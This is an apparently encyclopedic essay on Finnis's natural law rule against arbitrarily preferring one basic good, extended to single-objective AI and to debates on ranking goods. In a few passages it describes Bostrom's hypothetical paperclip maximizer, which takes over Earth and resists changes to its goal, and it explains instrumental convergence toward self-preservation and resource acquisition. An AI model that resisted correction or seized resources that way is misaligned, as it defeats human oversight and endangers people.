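# Finnis's rule against arbitrary preference among basic goods, applied to single-objective AI

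## What are basic goods, practical reasonableness and single-objective optimizers?

New natural law theory is an account of how a reasonable person should choose in light of several basic human goods, including life, knowledge and friendship. The American philosopher Germain Grisez began work on this ethical theory in the 1960s, and Joseph Boyle and John Finnis developed it with him. Finnis, the best known of the three, taught legal philosophy at Oxford and Notre Dame. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980; second edition 2011), he holds that a reasonable person does not ignore any basic human good, or arbitrarily discount or exaggerate it.

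A single-objective optimizer looks like an extreme case of what this rule forbids. Such a system picks whatever scores highest on one measure and gives weight to nothing else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Finnis wrote his rule for people. Applying it to machines is an argument from his texts, not a position that he or his school has taken.

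### Goods that people grasp by practical reason

According to Tollefsen's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, the theory grew out of Grisez's reading of Thomas Aquinas. Other readers of Aquinas study human nature first and derive from it what is good for human beings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) calls "derivationism". Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, reject this approach. They point out that the conclusion of sound reasoning contains nothing that its premises lack, so purely descriptive premises about human beings cannot yield a conclusion about what to do. Reasoning about action therefore needs its own starting points, which they look for in practical reason, or thinking directed to action.

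One way to find the starting points is to keep asking people why they do what they do. Someone enters a contest to win, and wants to win for the prize money or to show some ability. We can then ask why they want either of those. But people do stop deliberating and act, so the chain of reasons must end somewhere. Grisez and colleagues use "basic good" to mean a reason that needs no further reason behind it. Winning and wealth are instrumental goods, since people value them as means to other things.

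Finnis holds that the basic goods are self-evident, meaning that no set of facts proves them and they need no proof, though people are not born knowing them. With knowledge, for example, a person first feels curious about particular questions, then discovers that some have answers, and later sees that being well informed is better than being ignorant or muddled, for anyone and on any number of subjects. Finnis also defends the value of knowledge indirectly, arguing that anyone who seriously claims knowledge is worthless undercuts the claim by presenting it as true and worth knowing. He concedes that this defence works only for knowledge. For the other goods he relies on the reader's own reflection, with some support from anthropologists' evidence of what people everywhere pursue.

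Finnis's 1980 list of basic goods has seven entries. In the 2011 postscript, he preferred a list from a 1997 essay, which also has seven entries but divides the goods differently.

| 1980 | The list Finnis preferred in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Life, including health and safety | Bodily life, with health, vigour and safety |
| Knowledge for its own sake | Knowledge of reality, including aesthetic appreciation |
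| Aesthetic experience | (now part of knowledge) |
| Play | Skilful performance, in work or play, for its own sake |
| Friendship and other forms of sociability | Friendship and harmony between persons |
| (no separate entry) | Marriage |
| Practical reasonableness | Practical reasonableness, as harmony among feelings, judgments and behaviour |
| Religion | Harmony with the widest reaches and ultimate source of reality |

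Some of these terms are broad. Practical reasonableness is the good of applying one's intelligence to one's choices, way of life and character. "Religion" covers any serious concern with how human life relates to whatever order lies behind the universe, and Finnis finds a trace of that concern even in the atheist Jean-Paul Sartre. Marriage is the most disputed addition. In 1980 Finnis treated having children as part of the good of life and raising them as a matter of friendship and knowledge. He later decided that the union of a man and a woman has a purpose that neither life nor friendship covers.

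Finnis never insisted on the exact number of basic goods, and others in the tradition count differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mark Murphy's list, which includes happiness, and those of Chappell and Jonathan Crowe, which include pleasure. Finnis leaves pleasure off. He borrows Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked for a lifetime while they floated in a tank. He thinks a sensible person would refuse to plug in, because people want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it. The encyclopedia also records a sharper objection, that people pursue power and prestige at least as keenly as beauty, yet natural law theorists leave power and prestige off their lists. Finnis replies that having an urge does not show that its object is good, since the urge to take more than one's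 share is common but corresponds to no intelligible good. He offers little further argument to readers who do not already see the difference between urges that correspond to a good and urges that don't. These disagreements matter less for an AI that only makes paperclips, because no one lists paperclips as a basic good.

### Participating in a good

Finnis prefers to speak of participating in a basic good, because "pursuing" and "realizing" one suggest a target that a person reaches and then leaves behind. A scholar can finish a book or a study of some body of theory, but knowledge, the good these projects participate in, is never finished and stays open to endless other projects by anyone. People can also participate in a good during an activity rather than gain it as a result, as two friends participate in friendship while they spend an evening together.

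Grisez and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing a purpose from a good. A purpose is a concrete state of affairs, such as a patient's recovery from an illness. The good, in this case health, is what makes that state of affairs worth a rational person's interest. The recovery is one instance of health, and countless other actions produce instances of it in other people. Grisez and colleagues also hold that goods are aspects of the fulfilment of persons, so no one can accumulate health or friendship apart from the people who are healthy or are friends.

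### The nine requirements

Knowing the goods does not yet tell anyone how to choose among courses of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a robber who kills for money that he will spend on genuine goods. His act has an intelligible point, and it is plainly wrong. For Finnis the guidance comes from practical reasonableness, which is one of the basic goods and also governs how a person takes part in all the others. He sets out nine requirements:

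1. Form a coherent plan of life, a harmonious set of lasting commitments, instead of drifting from one craving to the next.
2. Leave no basic good out of account, and do not arbitrarily discount or exaggerate any.
3. Show no arbitrary preference among persons, a demand that the Golden Rule expresses.
4. Keep enough detachment from any particular project that its failure would not drain life of meaning.
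5. Stay faithful to general commitments, and look for better ways of carrying them out.
6. Use efficient means to reasonable purposes.
7. Respect every basic good in every act, which rules out choosing directly against one.
8. Foster the common good of one's communities.
9. Follow one's conscience, even where it errs without one's knowing it.

In 1980 Finnis gave these nine requirements no common source. He remarked only that philosophers had identified each of them over two thousand years, and that each had at least one philosopher who treated it as the supreme rule. By 2011 he considered this a serious failure of the chapter. In the postscript he supplies a master principle, which he had worked out with Grisez and Boyle in the 1980s. It holds that every choice, and every other act of will, should be open to integral human fulfilment, which means the flourishing of all human persons and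 communities in all the basic goods. The requirements now specify this principle, each identifying one way a choice can fail to be open to that fulfilment. The eighth applies the principle to life in communities, and the ninth is little more than a restatement of practical reasonableness itself.

Grisez and two colleagues give the example of a library user who finds a new novel on the reserve shelf, throws away the six-month waiting list attached to it and takes the book home. Reading the novel is worthwhile, but eagerness has narrowed the borrower's reasoning to one good for one person, leaving out the interests of everyone on the list. In their view, immoral choices typically respond to one part of human good as though it were the whole.

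They describe integral human fulfilment as an ideal against which a person can test a proposed choice, and they warn against mistaking it for a very large goal. It takes in all persons, past, present and future, and new dimensions of the goods keep unfolding over time. Nobody could bring it about through "some sort of human billion-year plan". It is also not an eighth good, or a super-good made from the others.

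The master principle may not be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Grisez's defence of it assumes that a proper response to the goods must aim toward a complete human community, which is a large assumption. Finnis had earlier used a procedure that assumed less, in which he showed that a choice was wrong by showing that it presupposed something false about the goods, for example that one of them has no value. This simpler argument supported the rule against arbitrary preference before the master principle did.

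### Objective functions and the paperclip maximizer

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible outcome a score. Maximizing it means choosing the option with the highest score. Suppose a bus company uses software to choose among timetables, and the objective function *f* is the number of passengers per day. Timetable A carries 900 passengers and leaves each driver a thirty-minute break. B carries 940 and leaves ten minutes. C carries 941 and leaves no break. The software selects C because *f*(C) = 941 is the highest score, so the drivers lose their breaks for one more passenger than B carries. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual method is to weight each possible score by its probability and add the results. A fourth timetable with an even chance of 1,000 or 880 passengers scores ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 880 = 940, so the software still selects C.

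The formula has no term for breaks, so their loss is a side effect, neither the software's goal nor a means to it. In a real company, a manager would notice and change the formula, and the software can do nothing worse than print a bad timetable, but the paperclip story removes both safeguards.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a single-objective optimizer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field, whose well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goals. Its top goal is to make paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change the goal. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine starts as an AI that manages production in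 a factory. The 2003 paper also mentions a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence brings about a world that people would now call desirable but that turns out to have lost things essential to human flourishing. Readers of Finnis may find this second failure more familiar.

According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example works well because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer, stir no feelings. More appealing goals have the same problem. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that maximizes the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, by rearranging human faces.

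In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that a very clever system could still have a silly goal. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. He claims only that such combinations are possible, and he allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Intelligence in this sense is close to the efficiency in Finnis's sixth requirement and includes little of the other eight.

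His other thesis, instrumental convergence, concerns means. Some intermediate aims would help an agent toward almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to adopt them. These aims include continuing to exist, having resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. A paperclip maximizer would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so the change would be bad by the standard of its present goal. This is a tendency with exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its promises so that others would deal with it. Both theses rest on conceptual argument, and neither is a prediction that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer.

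A paperclip total resembles a good in which people participate only in that it can never be completed. Each new paperclip adds one more unit to the same count, and the count would keep its value for the machine even if no person were left alive. Whether Finnis's rule can explain what is wrong with such a machine depends on whether the rule has sound grounds and whether a rule for human choosers can apply to a machine at all. For less fanciful systems, the questions are whether a machine with more objectives, perhaps one for every basic good, would satisfy the rule, and whether an ordinary program that only plays chess or reads X-rays breaks it.

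## What exactly does Finnis's rule forbid, and what does it allow?

Finnis gives the rule against arbitrary preference about a page and a half of *Natural Law and Natural Rights*. He states it in the first sentence, then explains how a person can concentrate on a few goods for a lifetime without breaking it, and accuses the American political philosopher John Rawls of breaking it. Finnis doesn't correct this passage in his 2011 postscript. He does write there that his discussion of consequences can stand and that his discussion of respect for every good needs substantial correction, so he probably saw little to correct here. But his later remarks on the word "arbitrary" affect how to read the passage.

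### Leaving out, discounting and exaggerating

Finnis's rule forbids "leaving out of account, or arbitrary discounting or exaggeration" of any basic good. The word "arbitrary" applies to discounting and exaggerating but not to leaving out, so on a strict reading nobody ever has a good reason to leave a basic good out of account. A few pages earlier, Finnis writes that in the abstract we have no such reason. Leaving friendship out of account means giving it no weight as a reason for acting. A manager with no friends of her own can still give it weight, for example by keeping a colleague's evenings free so that he can see his friends. Discounting a good means counting it for less than it is worth, as people do when they think play is only for children. Exaggerating a good means counting it for more than it is worth, which usually involves discounting another. A researcher who thinks health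 matters only because sick people discover less has exaggerated knowledge and discounted life.

Finnis does not define the three offences separately, but he gives examples when he discusses impartiality among persons. People set the rule aside, he writes, if they are indifferent to death and disease, prefer trash to art, favour the comforts of ignorance and illusion, or repress all play as unworthy of human beings. So do people who praise self-aggrandizement and despise friendship, and people who treat the search for the ultimate source of things as worthless, as a tool of statecraft or as a pastime for the leisured. The examples cover every good on his 1980 list except practical reasonableness. The statecraft example shows that someone can promote a good and still break the rule. A ruler who builds temples to keep his subjects obedient breaks it, even if he does more to promote religion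 than anyone else in the country, because he values religion only as an instrument.

The rule also forbids overvaluing things that are not basic goods. Finnis names wealth, opportunity (which he equates with power in an endnote), reputation and pleasure. Wealth and opportunity are instrumental. Reputation has value as a reassuring sign of real achievements. He thinks pleasure is part of fully realizing at least some basic goods, but gives no intelligible reason for acting by itself. He retells Luke's parable of a man who spends all his energy gathering riches to eat and drink up, and who dies that night. Finnis uses it to show why people need a coherent plan of life, but it illustrates overvaluation equally well.

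This part of the rule depends on the list of basic goods, and the list's weak point is its treatment of pleasure. *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Mark Murphy, gives two everyday examples. Someone with a headache takes an aspirin. Someone who loves the smell of coffee steps into a coffee shop, enjoys the smell for a moment and leaves without buying anything. Both actions make immediate sense, and the reviewer, another natural law theorist, thinks that avoiding pain and seeking pleasure are fundamental reasons for them. If that is right, Finnis himself discounts a basic good when he ranks pleasure with reputation. The rule could still stand, because it can work with any list, but different people would be breaking it.

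The reviewer also argues that the flourishing of the Amazon's ecology is good apart from any benefit to human beings. Finnis's rule covers only human goods, so someone who lets a forest die breaks the rule only if human beings lose something.

### Giving one good priority

Finnis accepts that any coherent plan of life will concentrate on some basic goods at the expense of others, perhaps permanently. As Tollefsen points out, every choice neglects some good for the sake of the one chosen, so the theory cannot treat neglect as wrong in itself. A plan is reasonable if it rests on an assessment of one's capacities, circumstances and even tastes, but unreasonable if it rests on devaluing a basic good or overvaluing something like wealth. The same plan could therefore be reasonable for one person and unreasonable for another, depending on why each adopted it.

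Finnis gives the example of a scholar who has little taste or capacity for friendship and feels that life would have no savour without the pursuit of knowledge. The rule allows this scholar to live for knowledge, but not to deny that friendship and human life are good in themselves. A person may have no taste for a good, but Finnis calls it "stupid or arbitrary" to think, speak or act as if the good were not real.

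Suppose two historians keep the same hours, and neither has a close friend. Anna turns down dinner invitations because company tires her and the archive opens at eight, but she is glad that her colleagues enjoy each other. Paul thinks friendship is a waste of anyone's time, and he advises his students to drop their friends until they have finished their theses. Their diaries might look identical for years, but only Paul breaks the rule. The difference may not show until a colleague falls ill and would like a visitor, which Anna, unlike Paul, can see as a reason to stop work for an afternoon.

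Finnis holds that each of us has a personal order of priority among the basic goods, partly stable and partly shifting, and that without one we could not act purposefully. The reasons for this order are our temperament, upbringing, capacities and opportunities, not any difference in rank among the goods themselves. A scholar who gives up a career to nurse a sick spouse, or risks death to save someone from drowning, has changed plans, but knowledge has not become less valuable. A reasonable priority therefore has to stay open to revision, since the circumstances that support it can change.

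Finnis has a separate requirement, detachment, against exaggerating the importance of a project. He thinks that only a basic good or a general commitment can have unconditional significance, and he calls giving it to one particular objective fanaticism. An editor who would find life meaningless if her edition of Aristotle failed lacks detachment, though her view of every basic good may be perfectly sound. But Finnis asks for detachment partly so that people remain open to all the goods as their circumstances change, so someone who lacks it is likely to break the rule against arbitrary preference too.

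### Reasonable allowance

Anna can give her whole life to history, but Finnis asks more of her than agreeing that friendship is good. At the end of the passage, he criticizes anyone who treats a basic good as of no account and never asks whether their plan of life "makes reasonable allowance" for taking part in it and for avoiding its opposite. He says such a person is irrational and stunts or mutilates themselves and those in their care.

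In this sentence Finnis joins two failings, treating a good as worthless and never asking about it, so he does not quite say that failing to ask is enough to break the rule. But the two are hard to separate in practice. Someone who goes forty years without wondering whether their work leaves room for friendship is treating friendship as worthless, whatever they would say if asked. The rule is therefore most naturally read as including a duty to ask. A person must also leave room to take part in the good, which requires more than agreeing that it is good. For Anna, who has little capacity for more, this might mean writing to one old friend.

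Finnis sets no minimum. He says elsewhere that there is no recipe or blueprint for harmonizing one's commitments, and his account of practical reasonableness relies on good judgment in particular cases. The rule therefore makes it much easier to identify people who have never considered a good than to settle disputes between people who have considered it and made different allowances for it.

Finnis applies the same standard to anyone responsible for other people, naming the statesman, the father and the mother. He thinks it quite unreasonable for scholarly parents to insist that each child meet the standards of excellence they chose for themselves. He thinks it even more unreasonable to deny that knowledge is a form of excellence, or to plan for ignorance and muddle in oneself or in others.

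Responsibility for others also makes the rule stricter, though Finnis does not spell this out. The reasons that excuse a narrow plan are personal. Anna's lack of taste for company is a reason for her to spend her evenings in the archive, but it is no guide to how her daughter should spend hers. A parent who arranges a child's life around the parent's own tastes lacks the only justification the rule offers for concentrating on a few goods. For the same reason, a plan that is reasonable for one person can become unreasonable when that person applies it to a whole school or city.

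A separate requirement forbids choosing directly against a basic good, but a parent can break the rule against arbitrary preference without making such a choice. A father who has never thought about whether his son has friends has not chosen against friendship, but he still fails to make reasonable allowance for it.

### Finnis's complaint against Rawls

Rawls asks in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. To choose, they need some idea of what is good for them, so Rawls gives them what he calls a thin theory of the good. It contains things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted, chiefly liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, and self-respect. The choosers may not treat truth, art, play or friendship as valuable in themselves. Rawls wants the result to be impartial among people with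 different ideas of how to live.

Finnis objects that Rawls's thin theory of the good leaves out the basic goods and puts useful but secondary things in their place. He calls this a radical "emaciation of human good" for which Rawls gives no satisfactory reason. He thinks Rawls confuses two kinds of impartiality. A principle of justice should not favour one person over another merely because they are different people, but that doesn't mean it should be neutral between knowledge and ignorance or between art and trash. A policy that favours knowledge favours a good that any person can share in, so it need not be biased against anyone.

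Rawls could reply that, like Finnis's scholar, he sets a good aside for a particular purpose without denying that it is good. Much of the support for this reply is in Finnis's own endnotes, where he records that Rawls does not deny that people can compare intrinsic values and grants that their activities differ vastly in excellence. Rawls only keeps these judgments out of the choice of basic principles. Finnis would answer that the rule also forbids acting as if the goods were not real, and that choosing principles of justice by a procedure that ignores them does this.

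The dispute is about whether a democracy's need for terms that people with different ideals can share is a good enough reason to set the basic goods aside. Finnis thinks it is not. He argues in the postscript that respect for people does not forbid treating them in ways they could not accept without changing their minds, since they may be mistaken about important practical truths. Tollefsen notes that Grisez and Boyle, who belonged to the same school, proposed a theory of limited government indebted to Rawls, while Finnis held that government should consider the basic goods. A person can therefore accept the rule for individual lives and still doubt that it refutes the thin theory.

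### What makes a preference arbitrary

In 1980, Finnis used "arbitrary" for a preference that treats a difference as important without a good reason. His sense is narrower and more critical than the ordinary one, which covers any choice made for no particular reason, such as taking the left-hand cup from two identical ones. He calls the thin theory arbitrary because, in his view, no satisfactory reason supports it. In the passage on impartiality among persons, he adds that the mere fact that "A is A and is not B" is no reason to value one person's well-being above another's.

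In the 2011 postscript, Finnis adds that "arbitrary" in the rule about persons refers to reason being deflected by "sub-rational preferences or aversions". He does not repeat this explanation for the rule about goods, but his restatement of the master principle makes it natural to extend the explanation to that rule. Under that principle, people should let nothing except the basic reasons for action shape their practical thinking. It permits a person to put themselves and their dependants first, provided that reasons support the priority and it does not come from "emotional preferences as such". The library user who took home the reserved novel acted on an emotional preference of that kind.

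The gloss may seem to conflict with the 1980 text, which lets people shape their plans around their tastes, because a taste looks much like a sub-rational preference. Finnis does not address the conflict directly, but the words "as such" suggest a resolution. A person can treat a taste as a fact to reason about. Someone who finds music dull will take part in it poorly and will probably give it up, so their taste is a good reason to spend the time on something else. The same taste deflects reason when it leads them to conclude that music is worthless, or to close the school orchestra. Finnis also holds that in a well-ordered person feelings support reasonable motives, so he isn't asking anyone to choose without feeling.

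The same human choices are usually arbitrary on both accounts, because when no reason explains a preference, a feeling generally does. If a chooser had no feelings, its choice could be arbitrary on one account but not the other.

In an essay excerpted on Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thought, the natural law theorist Robert George argues that choices between worthwhile options can have right and wrong answers even if no common scale measures the options' value. He was responding to a Professor Wright, who supposed that they could not. Finnis's rule is an example of how this could work, since it counts only some choices between basic goods as arbitrary. A student gifted in both history and medicine has good reasons for either, so she could choose either without being arbitrary in Finnis's sense. But her choice would be arbitrary if she picked history because she had decided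 that healing people is trivial, and we can see this without measuring knowledge against health.

### Murphy's version of the rule

The American philosopher Mark Murphy defends a similar principle in *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001), under the heading "Against Dismissing or Devaluing Aspects of Well-Being". It is the first of his principles for judging plans of action. The others concern devaluing persons, deliberately destroying an instance of a good as a means to something else, and inefficiency. Each of these has a counterpart among Finnis's nine requirements. Murphy's separate principles for judging agents cover faults such as flightiness, stubbornness and idleness.

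Murphy's heading mentions dismissing and devaluing goods but omits exaggerating them, which Finnis includes. Within a fixed list of goods, this may make little difference, because a person who exaggerates the value of knowledge normally devalues another good in doing so. Finnis's mention of exaggeration is more useful against people who overvalue things that are not on the list, such as money.

The larger difference is in how Murphy justifies the principle. According to Murphy's entry on natural law ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book works out in detail the simpler method of Finnis's 1980 text, which looks for false assumptions about the basic goods. The rule against devaluing would then be justified because a plan that dismisses friendship makes sense only if friendship gives people no reason to act. That assumption is false, since friendship is a basic good, so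 the plan is a defective response to friendship. Anna's plan is allowed because it assumes only that she has little gift for company, which is true.

On this account, the fault is a mistake about the goods, whether or not a feeling caused it. But the method requires a good deal of reliable knowledge about what the goods are like, and the encyclopedia entry concedes that it is debatable whether such knowledge is available.

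Davenport (2003), in *A Critical Review of Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, praises Murphy's theory of value but objects to the basic moral norms Murphy draws from his list of basic goods, and to his treatment of peace of mind and happiness as basic goods. As with pleasure and Finnis's list, disagreement about what counts as a basic good leads to disagreement about what people may reasonably neglect.

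### A test for plans and choices

Finnis's text supports four questions about any plan or choice, though it does not set them out as a checklist. A plan or choice that gets a "no" to any of them breaks the rule. Spending little or no time on a good does not by itself produce a "no".

1. Does the chooser count every basic good that the choice affects as a reason for acting, and value it for itself instead of only as a means?
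2. If the plan puts one good ahead of others, does the priority rest on capacities, circumstances or tastes, and not on a belief or feeling that the other goods are worth less?
3. Do secondary things such as wealth, power and reputation count only for what they contribute to the basic goods?
4. Has the chooser asked whether the plan makes reasonable allowance for the other goods, both in the chooser's own life and in the lives of those in the chooser's care?

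## Why should ranking one basic good above the others be arbitrary?

Anna puts knowledge first because the archive suits her, and Paul puts it first because he thinks friendship is a waste of time. Suppose a third historian, Clare, thinks friendship is good in itself but knowledge is better, for her and for everyone else. She visits her sick colleagues, but when knowledge and friendship conflict and nothing else settles the matter, she thinks anyone ought to choose knowledge.

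Clare doesn't treat friendship as worthless, but she breaks the rule too, because her priority rests on a belief that friendship is less valuable. This demanding result is correct only if the basic goods have no order of value, which natural law theorists have debated since 1980.

### The argument from shifting attention

Finnis (2011), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, gives three reasons for thinking that there is no objective hierarchy among the basic goods:

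1. Each is as self-evidently good as the others.
2. None is merely an aspect of another, or merely a means to another.
3. A person who focuses on any one of them can reasonably regard it as the most important.

Finnis thinks the third reason includes the other two, and he spends most of the discussion on it. Someone absorbed in the search for truth can see life as a mere precondition and play as frivolous. Someone who is drowning, or thinking about their child who died soon after birth, values life simply as life and sees knowledge and play as optional extras. Someone who reflects that people spend most of their time working to afford leisure may come to see play as the point of everything. We can shift our focus to each of the basic goods in this way, and whichever one we focus on seems the most important.

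The first two reasons do not establish the conclusion by themselves. Two mountains can both be obviously high, and neither is part of the other, but one may still be higher. It doesn't help that each looks the highest to a walker at its foot, because that depends on where the walker is standing. Similarly, a drowning person may think only of life because they are about to lose it, which shows little about life's value compared with friendship.

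Finnis could answer that the walker is mistaken about the mountain, whereas the person focused on knowledge is being reasonable. But if knowledge did rank above play, a person who thought play was most important would also be mistaken, however natural the thought. So in using the word "reasonably", Finnis assumes much of what he needs to prove.

Each basic good can seem the most important when a person focuses on it, but elsewhere in the book Finnis gives a reason to distrust this appearance. He writes that each of his nine requirements of practical reasonableness can seem the most important in the same way. Yet focusing on each requirement in turn had not revealed the master principle that he later found behind them. The goods might also have an order that focusing on each one doesn't reveal.

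The argument does show that no ranking is self-evident. If one good were obviously supreme, people would not stop seeing it as supreme just by thinking about something else. Anyone who ranks the goods therefore needs a further argument, and Clare cannot just assert that knowledge is best.

In his 2011 postscript, Finnis corrects the conclusion. He now prefers to say that there is "no single, objective hierarchy" of value, and adds that there are various hierarchies. Life is the most necessary good, since it is a precondition of the others, and passing on life shares in this necessity. Practical reasonableness is above the other goods in that it directs how people pursue them. Neither hierarchy implies that the higher good is worth more, but they do support some priorities. Even without deciding whether life is worth more than music, someone who will die without an operation has a reason to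 have it before going to a concert, because they must be alive to go to concerts.

### Goods without a common measure

Finnis also holds that the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. He compares adding them up to adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. Each is a quantity, but the three have no sum. We could adopt units in which the page has six times as many square inches as the book has ounces, but other units would give another ratio, and adopting a system of units is different from calculating within it. He thinks people do something similar when they commit themselves to a way of life. Their commitments bring the goods into a relation that helps them choose, but they don't arrive at those commitments by calculation. He uses the comparison with quantities mainly against theories on which people should maximize the total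 good.

Finnis still allows many comparisons that don't require weighing one basic good against another. He ranks basic goods above instrumental ones, and human good above the good of animals. When some damage is inevitable, stunning is better than wounding, wounding is better than maiming, and maiming is better than death, because these are increasing harms to the same good in the same person. A remedy that heals and relieves pain is better than one that only relieves pain, because it does everything the other does and more.

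In 1987, Grisez and two colleagues, including Finnis, argued that basic goods are incommensurable. If two basic goods had a common measure, either they would be the same kind of thing, and so not two different goods, or they would reduce to something more basic that measured both, and so not be basic themselves. Grisez and his colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to call one basic good better than another.

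They then make a separate claim, that the options in a particular choice can be incommensurable even when they offer the same good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday may serve exactly the same interests, but each has some appeal that the other lacks. They admit that they had sometimes confused this claim with the earlier one.

Finnis repeats this claim in his postscript and applies it to graver choices. According to Finnis, for example, Socrates would let two people die, himself included, rather than kill one innocent person. All three lives are instances of the same good, but each belongs to a distinct person who is not a mere means to anyone else's well-being, and killing also shapes the killer's character. Finnis therefore denies that two lives simply outweigh one.

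### Measuring and comparing

Two things may have no common measure and still be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* keeps the word "incommensurable" for things that lack a cardinal scale, one whose numbers express how much. It calls two things "incomparable" if no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them. Mather (2002), in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, gives the example of a card game in which spades always trump diamonds, so a three of spades beats a nine of diamonds without any need to measure by how much. His moral example is that the requirement not to kill is clearly stronger than the requirement to keep a trivial promise, though the two may share no unit.

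Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, reports that natural law theorists all accept that the basic goods are incommensurable but disagree about whether they are comparable. Finnis's school denies that they are, both for whole categories of good and for particular instances.

The distinction exposes a gap in the 1987 argument. If the argument works, it shows that the basic goods have no common unit. But things can be ranked without a common unit, so it does not follow that no good is better than another. Finnis's example of the page does not close this gap. Nobody can add or rank a page's size and the number six, but knowledge and friendship might be more like spades and diamonds, which can be ranked.

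Spades beat diamonds only because the players have agreed on a rule, though, and a natural law theorist needs a basis for ranking that doesn't depend on agreement. Any comparison has to be in some respect, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a covering value. Shea proposes human flourishing, so that one good is better than another if it contributes more to a person's flourishing. Finnis could reply that flourishing consists of the basic goods, so it provides no independent standard for ranking them. This would be a serious objection to a general theory of ranking, but Shea claims only that some basic goods are objectively comparable in some cases, other things being equal. He relies mainly on cases where people compare them with confidence.

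### Great and trivial instances

The most persuasive cases compare a substantial instance of one good with a slight instance of another. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, Koons thinks that any rational and uncorrupted mind sees at once that saving a young, innocent person's life matters more than trivial play. In one of Shea's examples, an artist gains more from finishing the greatest painting of her life than from going for a run.

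Koons generalizes from such cases, arguing that a nearly perfect instance of one good is better than a marginal instance of another, other things being equal. He imagines someone who deliberately settles for mediocrity by avoiding every activity at which they could excel. A life with some excellence seems better, even if the excellence is in painting and the mediocrity is in singing.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, but they do not seem exactly equal either. *Parity of Value* (2007) explains why. If the two were exactly equal, any increase in Mozart's creativity would put him ahead, but a slightly more creative Mozart would still not be more creative than Michelangelo.

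Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are nonetheless comparable. She imagines Talentlessi, a very bad composer. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so a composer can be compared with a painter and sculptor. Talentlessi could then be improved a little at a time until he is as good as Mozart. If no small improvement can make a comparable pair incomparable, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

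The premise about small improvements is open to doubt, because similar reasoning fails for heaps. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Even so, the first step alone is a problem for Finnis's school, because a single clear comparison between a great instance of one basic good and a trivial instance of another refutes the claim that instances of different basic goods are never comparable.

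The goods themselves may still have no hierarchy, because comparisons between particular instances of them run in both directions. A lifelong friendship is worth more than knowing how many alien species there are in *Star Wars* (Shea's example of a trivial truth), but discovering the structure of DNA is worth more than a pleasant chat in a lift. Someone can accept both judgments without ranking friendship and knowledge. They don't help Clare, who needs knowledge in general to be better than friendship in general. Parity would even fit Finnis's view quite well. If a life of scholarship and a life full of friends are on a par, neither is better, and people may choose between them according to their capacities and tastes.

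### Ranking whole goods

Shea thinks that some whole goods matter more than others, as life and health matter more to human flourishing than the appreciation of beauty does. He imagines a villain who makes a captive choose between a brain injury that would destroy much of the captive's memory, language and ability to deal with other people, and a bodily injury that would take away the ability to walk or see. Most people would choose the bodily injury, which Shea takes to show that psychological flourishing matters more than physical flourishing. But the brain injury would damage knowledge, friendship and practical reasonableness all at once, so the choice is not a clean comparison of one good with another.

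His example of infants is harder for Finnis to answer. A baby's physical and mental development matters more to its well-being than aesthetic experience does, and the baby has no plan of life that could explain this ranking. Finnis could say that a child who survives can enjoy music later, but this explains the priority of survival better than it explains other priorities in raising a child.

Shea also describes a workaholic who gives his wife and children hardly any time, and a fitness enthusiast who neglects all serious intellectual activity. He thinks their plans are flawed because they get the order of value wrong. Finnis can criticize both plans without ranking the goods, since neither plan makes reasonable allowance for the good it neglects.

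Ralph McInerny, a follower of Aquinas who taught at Notre Dame, defended the older view that one good ranks above the others. In *The Principles of Natural Law*, published the year Finnis's book first appeared, McInerny (1980) calls Finnis's view "basic value egalitarianism" and points out that Aristotle and Aquinas both rejected it. They held that contemplation, the use of reason to consider the truth, is objectively the highest activity.

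Aquinas also arranged the precepts of natural law in three groups. The first concerns staying alive, an inclination human beings share with everything that has a definite nature. The second concerns sex and raising children, which they share with other animals. The third concerns knowledge, life in society and reasonable conduct, which are unique to human beings. Finnis replies that this order may describe humanity's place in the universe but is irrelevant to the value of the goods. He adds that Aquinas doesn't use it in his own ethics, since Aquinas forbids deliberate attacks on life even to preserve someone's friendship with God, a good from the third group. But this prohibition doesn't show that the order is irrelevant to value, because Aquinas could consistently think that friendship with God is worth more than life and also that nobody may kill for its sake.

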